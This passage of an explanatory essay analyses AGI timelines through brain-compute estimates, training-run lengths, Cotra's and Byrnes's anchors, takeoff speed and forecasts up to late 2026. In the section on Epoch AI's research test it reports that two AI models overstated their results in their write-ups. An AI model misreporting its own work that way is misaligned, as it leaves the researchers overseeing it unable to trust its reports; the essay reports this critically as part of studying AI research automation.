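The card does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, about a twelfth of Carlsmith's central estimate. Byrnes preferred lower numbers at every step: 10¹⁴ synapses, a firing rate closer to 0.1 than to 1 per second, and one FLOP per signal. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He then divided this by perhaps another 100 to account for implementing the algorithm directly, though he admitted he gave no justification for that number. He concluded that 10¹⁴ was a very conservative upper limit.

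The firing rate is a weak point in the claim. The recordings described earlier, from people doing memory tasks, had a median of 2 spikes per second. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses using one FLOP per signal come to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, more than twice what the card can do. The claim would then depend on the unexplained factor of 100.

Memory might also be a problem. Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read through 100 times per second. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card's 24 gigabytes of memory can hold. Byrnes still stood by his 75%. He thought that if he was badly wrong, it would most likely be because researchers missed some trick the brain uses to save computation and made up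 for it with more hardware.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were far less optimistic about hardware at the time. Their median estimate of the computing power needed for a human-level AGI, five years after its first demonstration, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 3,600 of these cards.

If one card can run the AGI, a few cards might be enough to train it. By age 20, a competent engineer's brain has done about 20 times as much computation as it does in a year of work. Byrnes cites an estimate that training a language model takes several hundred million times as much computation as a year of use. He had no good explanation for the difference, except that the algorithms are different.

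But a card that runs the AGI at exactly human speed would also need 20 years to train it. More cards could shorten this if the work can be split efficiently among them. If the extra factor of 100 is real, the AGI needs at most about 10¹² FLOP per second to run at human speed, and a single card could run it 83 times faster than that. Twenty years of learning would then take about three months. Since Byrnes couldn't justify the factor, the gaming PC estimate is much better evidence that brain-like AGI could be cheap than that it would learn quickly.

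### Training runs have passed the human lifetime

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Google had trained PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by May 2022, according to Epoch AI. The largest training runs therefore passed Cotra's figure for a human childhood within two years of her report.

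The largest training runs have grown enormously since then. Alexander cites an estimate that the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold each year. If the largest runs have kept to this rate since PaLM, those of late 2026 use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 800 times the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human childhood. This is an extrapolation, but even at a much slower rate of growth they would use far more than one childhood's worth.

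The price of a childhood's worth of computation, 10²⁴ FLOP, has fallen sharply. At Cotra's price it was $10 million. In 2023, Byrnes noted that anyone could rent eight A100 chips for less than $10 an hour. At that rate, the total would be around $2 million if the chips ran at half their peak speed. In 2025, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. On that trend, 10²⁴ FLOP costs roughly $400,000 at the end of 2026.

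Alexander finds that Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, an easier task on which researchers had already found most of the big improvements. She had also warned that this was the part of the model she had studied least. With all the corrections, computation adjusted for better algorithms grew 10.7-fold per year instead of 3.6-fold. An updated version of her model then gives AGI in 2030. Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040 by 2022.

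Yudkowsky regards his criticism as clearly correct in retrospect, but Alexander considers it only partly correct. Yudkowsky had expected people to find a new approach long before brute force would have succeeded in the 2050s. No such approach had appeared by 2026, but the existing one had progressed so fast that the 2050s looked much too late.

These events are strong evidence against the lifetime anchor as Cotra defined it, which assumed that the methods of 2020 were within a modest factor of the brain's efficiency. If the largest runs now use 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and algorithms have become three times more efficient every year for six years, those runs are equivalent to about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 60 times her median for the lifetime anchor, and today's models still can't do the full range of human intellectual work. Her distribution had a long upper tail, so this doesn't rule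 the anchor out. But her 5% looks reasonable, and the short-horizon estimate of 10³¹ looks much closer.

None of this tests Byrnes's version, because he never claimed that 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough for a neural network of the current kind, and nobody has run the algorithm he has in mind. The human brain shows that some process gets from birth to adult competence with limited computation, probably within a few powers of ten of 10²⁴ FLOP, but not how hard that process is to discover. The lifetime figure counts one child's learning but not the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the child's brain.

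Low prices could make the discovery more likely, because researchers can now afford many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime. The commenter who estimated the 2025 prices made this argument and pointed out that most of the probability in the lifetime anchor falls in the following ten years. The commenter thought this would justify at most about a 25% chance of AGI in that time without the progress in language models. In 2020, a shortage of money could still explain why a university group hadn't found the algorithm. But if thousands of groups can afford the computation and none of them finds the algorithm, each further year is some evidence that it is hard to find or needs more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

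## What faster learning does to estimates of when AGI arrives

Nobody can train an AGI until somebody has found an algorithm capable of learning what people learn. Engineers then have to turn the algorithm into fast, reliable software, and the software needs its education. The arrival date is the sum of these parts:

**arrival year = D + G + n × T**

D is the year somebody finds the algorithm, and G is the years of engineering that follow. T is the length of one full training run, as before, and n is the number of full runs that must happen one after another. The table uses Byrnes's 2021 guess of three to six years for G and shows how long AGI would take after the discovery.

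| Length of one run, T | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 33 to 36 years | 63 to 66 years |
| 3 years | 6 to 9 years | 9 to 12 years |
| 6 months | 3.5 to 6.5 years | 4 to 7 years |
| 2 weeks | 3 to 6 years, plus 2 weeks | 3 to 6 years, plus 4 weeks |

Cutting T from 30 years to three brings AGI forward by 27 years if one run is needed and by 54 if two are. Cutting it from six months to two weeks saves five and a half months with one run and 11 with two, much less than the three-year uncertainty about the engineering. If a tenth of the education has to happen in real time, T can't fall below two years, and AGI arrives at least five to eight years after the discovery.

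The table stops at two runs because Byrnes expected developers to need only one or two. He believed, for example, that OpenAI had trained the full GPT-3 model only once, using settings worked out in smaller experiments, and that the result had been good enough. He also assumed that developers could often repair a partly trained model instead of starting again.

GPT-3 may be a favourable example, because a language model's loss changes quite predictably with its size. A brain-like learner might do nothing interesting until it had several subjective years of experience, so small experiments would reveal much less. If developers needed 20 full runs in a row, cutting each run from six months to two weeks would save more than nine years.

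### Why a 30-year run is unlikely

Engineers can often finish sooner by delaying the start. Suppose a run would take T years, and *m* years of work would make it *k* times faster. The work is worth doing first if

*m* + T/*k* < T.

It would be worth spending a decade to make a 30-year run ten times faster, because the work and the run together would take only 13 years. Three months of work that made a one-year run four times faster would bring the finish forward by six months. Byrnes made this argument in *Foom & Doom 1*, asking why anyone would sit through a year-long run when a few months of work could make it much shorter. Developers could also start the slow run as insurance and abandon it if a faster one overtook it.

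The 30-year row therefore applies only if something prevents engineers from speeding up the run, such as an algorithm that can't be split across many chips or lessons that require waiting for real-world events. Inefficiency in the first version of the software wouldn't be enough.

### Byrnes's forecast in 2021

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes based the estimate of three to six years of engineering on the history of neural networks. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the current boom, appeared in 2012. By 2016 researchers had the main software tools for training such networks, and Google had a chip designed for them. OpenAI's GPT-2, with over a billion parameters, followed in 2019. Byrnes expected a new algorithm to take less than those seven years because it could use much of the money, hardware and expertise that neural networks had already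 attracted.

He thought it plausible that training would add less than five years, and that developers would have large, well-tested AGI systems less than ten years after the discovery. By "plausible" he meant a probability above roughly 25%, so he may have thought a longer wait more likely. If each training run took 140 days, as in his AlphaStar example, two runs and the engineering would take about four to seven years.

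This forecast assumes that there is an undiscovered algorithm that people can understand, and that no other kind of AI will have a transformative effect first. The second assumption looks much less safe now than it did in 2021. Byrnes made both assumptions for the sake of argument and said he didn't exactly believe them.

### Byrnes's forecast in 2025

By June 2025, Byrnes had a more extreme view. He guessed that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, researchers would need only 0 to 30 person-years to turn it into a superintelligence. In the scenario *AI 2027*, progress over the same range of abilities takes millions of person-years. Byrnes thought this stage would take at most two years, which is enough time for a team of 15 to do 30 person-years of work.

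Byrnes's main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. He cites as evidence the human brain, a single design that fits in a small genome but invented farming, computers and rockets. He also argues that brain-like AGI would not learn by imitating human text. A language model quickly picks up much of what people have written, but Byrnes expects it to have trouble going further. He compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which had to discover good chess moves for itself. He thinks anything that stopped such a system from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from looking impressive at all.

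Byrnes still expects the engineering work described in the 2021 forecast, but he expects researchers to make the algorithm fast and parallel early, when hardly anyone is paying attention. His zero to two years therefore measures how much warning people would get after the AI began to look important. Adding that figure to the date of discovery would leave out the time spent on the earlier engineering.

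The estimate of "maybe a couple weeks" for training assumes about ten H100s. On a single gaming card, Byrnes thought the same training might take many months. He also expected training to need a thousand times less computation than the language models of 2022. He estimated that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would need 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s at full speed would finish that in 23 days.

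These numbers are consistent only because Byrnes's estimate of the brain's computing power is low. With Carlsmith's central estimate, 20 years of brain activity comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take ten H100s two years. To finish in two weeks, developers would need about 520 H100s and an algorithm that could keep them all in use. AI companies have far more chips than that, so a higher estimate of the brain's computing power wouldn't delay AGI much.

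Training in weeks would make takeoff much faster, even though it barely changes the arrival date. If a machine completes a 20-year education in two weeks, it goes from the level of a 15-year-old to a 20-year-old's in three and a half days. In a three-year run, the same stage lasts nine months, which gives developers time to test the system and decide whether to continue. Training time also limits how often developers can replace the system with a redesigned one. They could complete 26 two-week runs in a year, but only two six-month runs.

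Byrnes wouldn't rule out an AI first looking relevant to AGI and becoming superintelligent within the same week, in a single run. The AI would not know everything, but it would keep learning quickly. If asked about an unfamiliar subject such as cryptocurrency, it might study for a day and gain months or years of subjective experience. At a hundred times human speed, one day is equivalent to a little over three months.

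### Would a weaker version come first?

In a comment under the post, Ryan Greenblatt argued that researchers would have a weaker version of the new AI well before they had an efficient one. They might combine it with language models, and they would probably first get it to work using enormous amounts of computation. Greenblatt expected somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster of chips more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

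Greenblatt suggested that an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts. Using Cotra's estimate for a lifetime, that is 10²⁷ FLOP, which a hundred thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would complete in about eight months. So if Greenblatt is right, the first AGI could arrive before anyone has an efficient algorithm, with a long transition to efficiency afterwards. His objection is a good reason to expect a slower takeoff than Byrnes does, but not to expect AGI to arrive later.

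Greenblatt also doubted that a simple idea would quickly lead to a finished system. He thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, even though researchers needed many years to develop one.

The two also disagreed about how much training separates human ability from superhuman ability. Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. He noted that one version of the program AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to beyond the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training, but progress within one run can look misleadingly fast.

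If ten H100s could train a brain-like AI to a skilled human's level in two weeks, 300 to 3,000 of them could take it to a strongly superhuman level in the same time. Greenblatt expects slower progress in practice, with each tenfold increase in computation adding about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. On his scale, a skilled player is two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one is 7.5 above it. Closing that gap would take about 38,000 times as much computation, or nearly 400,000 H100s for two weeks, and only the largest companies have that many. The speed of takeoff could therefore depend more on how much ability extra computation adds than on how long the first training run takes.

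Another commenter pointed out that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If human intelligence depends on 20 separate innovations, researchers might find a few of them, build a mediocre AGI, and spend years on the rest. Someone replied that people who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last part. Byrnes accepted that early versions would work badly, but thought language models could already do anything those versions could.

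To support this, he compared today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt answered that the comparison implies language models will automate a large share of human work before the new kind of AI overtakes them. That seems right, and it makes the new kind of AI less likely to arrive suddenly in an otherwise ordinary world.

In June 2026, Knoche objected that training an AGI would probably take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer card could supply. Most known ways of learning from less data use more computation, and existing programs that learn from little experience do so only in small worlds such as video games. He was less confident about running a trained AGI, which he thought might be possible on one card.

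A factor of 1,000 has little effect on when AGI arrives, because AI companies can use many thousands of chips at once. It has much more effect on who could build AGI. Byrnes expected that tens of thousands of groups could build it once the method was known, which would make regulation very difficult. If Knoche is right, governments could still control AGI by controlling large data centres.

### The same data gap as a reason for long timelines

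Yarrow Bouchard draws the opposite conclusion from how slowly current AI learns. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 0.1%, and possibly below 0.01%. Bouchard thinks general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and that a large collection of slowly learned skills is no substitute for this ability.

The main example is AlphaStar, which Bouchard credits with 60,000 years of practice. A professional player would have at most 23 years, even after playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. By that measure, people learn more than 2,500 times faster. Even with the 13,300 years calculated earlier, they learn about 580 times faster.

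Bouchard argues that companies can't make up for this with more computation and data. The post cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. For many skills, the data doesn't exist. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions are available, for example, because they are private. A person can still learn the job, but a system that needs thousands of times more examples can't. A skill may also change before the system has finished learning it, as strategies in StarCraft do.

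The argument about missing data is persuasive for current methods, because a large q is a serious obstacle when a machine has to collect its own experience. But Bouchard also relied on the claim that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any field. That claim is clearly false now that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics.

Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that current algorithms lack something important, but they disagree about D, the date when somebody will find it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guessed "probably 5 to 25 years", or 2030 to 2050. He noted that GPT-4 came only five years after the first large language models in 2018, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012.

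The size of the data gap is weak evidence of how long the discovery will take. Bouchard is right that nobody has shown the discovery to be close, but a probability below 0.1% needs evidence that it is far away. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, 0.1% over seven years would put the median almost 5,000 years in the future. The figure looks far too low, even though the chance probably rises over time and AGI by 2032 would leave only a few years for engineering and training.

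### Can AI find the algorithm sooner?

Speeding up the search for the discovery could change AGI's arrival date more than speeding up a training run. Byrnes's range for the discovery spans 20 years, and doubling the speed of the search could save up to 12 years. Shortening a six-month training run can't save even one year unless developers need several runs.

There is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research in general. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) concludes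 from METR's figures that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

If the same factor applied to a brain-like algorithm, Byrnes's 5 to 25 years would shrink to about 3 to 15, and the 3 to 6 years of engineering to about 2 to 3.5. But METR measured improvement in an existing kind of model at one company, and finding a different kind may require other skills. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic described Claude as able to handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, but a brain-like algorithm would itself be such a shift.

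Epoch AI tested this kind of invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

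This is only one method, and models improve quickly. Still, making a modest improvement to existing training is far easier than discovering how the brain learns. A model that couldn't match this one is unlikely to find a brain-like algorithm by itself. False reports of success would also be a serious problem in a long automated search, because later experiments would build on them.

Patel expects AI to do well at AI research because much of that research resembles the mathematics AI is already good at. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI companies care whether a method works and have little need for a deep theory, so an AI that patiently combined known ideas could be very useful. The researcher Sholto Douglas has told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because some of its main ingredients already existed.

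In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, AI researcher Lambert (2026) makes a narrower prediction. Lambert expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. In Lambert's view, this would make experiments much easier but would not make the models "dramatically different in nature". In the formula, this progress would shorten G much more than D.

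Byrnes is even more sceptical about D. He expects language models to help find the new algorithm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. To illustrate how a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, he used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried the same prize. This somewhat weakens his argument, although a computer can check a proof much more easily than it can tell whether a half-working learning algorithm is on the right track.

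Byrnes's own estimate of training time also makes an automated search look more promising. If ten H100s can train a brain-like AI in two weeks, researchers with 10,000 H100s could test 26,000 full versions in a year. If each run took six months, they could test only 2,000. Quick runs would help most once a version worked well enough for researchers to see which changes improved it. Before that, they might learn very little from thousands of failures.

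In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes says the main thing small companies lack is the right algorithm. If he is right, AI that is good at research could make AGI arrive much sooner, but only if it can invent new kinds of learning algorithm. Epoch's test suggests that the models of mid-2026 couldn't.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The most prominent recent forecasts are mostly about how soon AI will automate AI research and how much that will speed up progress. They include little about how long an AGI takes to learn.

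| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 | AI research will soon be automatic and will then accelerate |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 | AI has already sped up research |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Progress in mathematics will carry over to AI research |
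| Erdil | Median of 2040 for full automation | Faster AI research may soon run into limits |
| Byrnes (June 2025) | A new kind of AI between 2030 and 2050 | Somebody has to find a new algorithm |

Patel's forecast is the clearest case of one that changed without any change in learning speed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he was moderately pessimistic about the short term, partly because AI companies did not have a human-like learner. In June 2026, he doubted that models had become much more efficient at learning from data in recent years. Earlier this year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

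In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models' missing learning abilities make them less productive, but he now expects AI to become good enough at research to speed up progress dramatically anyway. Kokotajlo expects the same, and thinks the need for huge amounts of data will "melt away" once AI automates research. If they are wrong about that, both forecasts are much too early for jobs where data is scarce, though perhaps not for mathematics or programming.

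Erdil is less convinced that better AI will keep producing better AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will fit ten years of progress into about six months at some point in the next three years. His scenario assumes a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, so AI would have to use them much more efficiently. Learning from less data is one way to do that, so his forecast depends more on learning efficiency than Patel's does, but it depends little on whether a training run takes months or weeks.

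The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also leaves training time out of its main calculations. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses trends in the length of coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much AI companies earn to estimate when AI will automate programming. Training time affects these trends only indirectly, through how often companies release better models.

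If T were 30 years and training had yet to start, none of these forecasts could come true. Whether T is six months or two weeks also matters, unless AGI is several years away. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 forecast on 10 November 2026, less than 14 months before the end of 2027. That leaves time for two six-month training runs in a row, or 29 two-week runs. A training delay of a few months could move their forecast into 2028, but would hardly affect Erdil's forecast of 2040.
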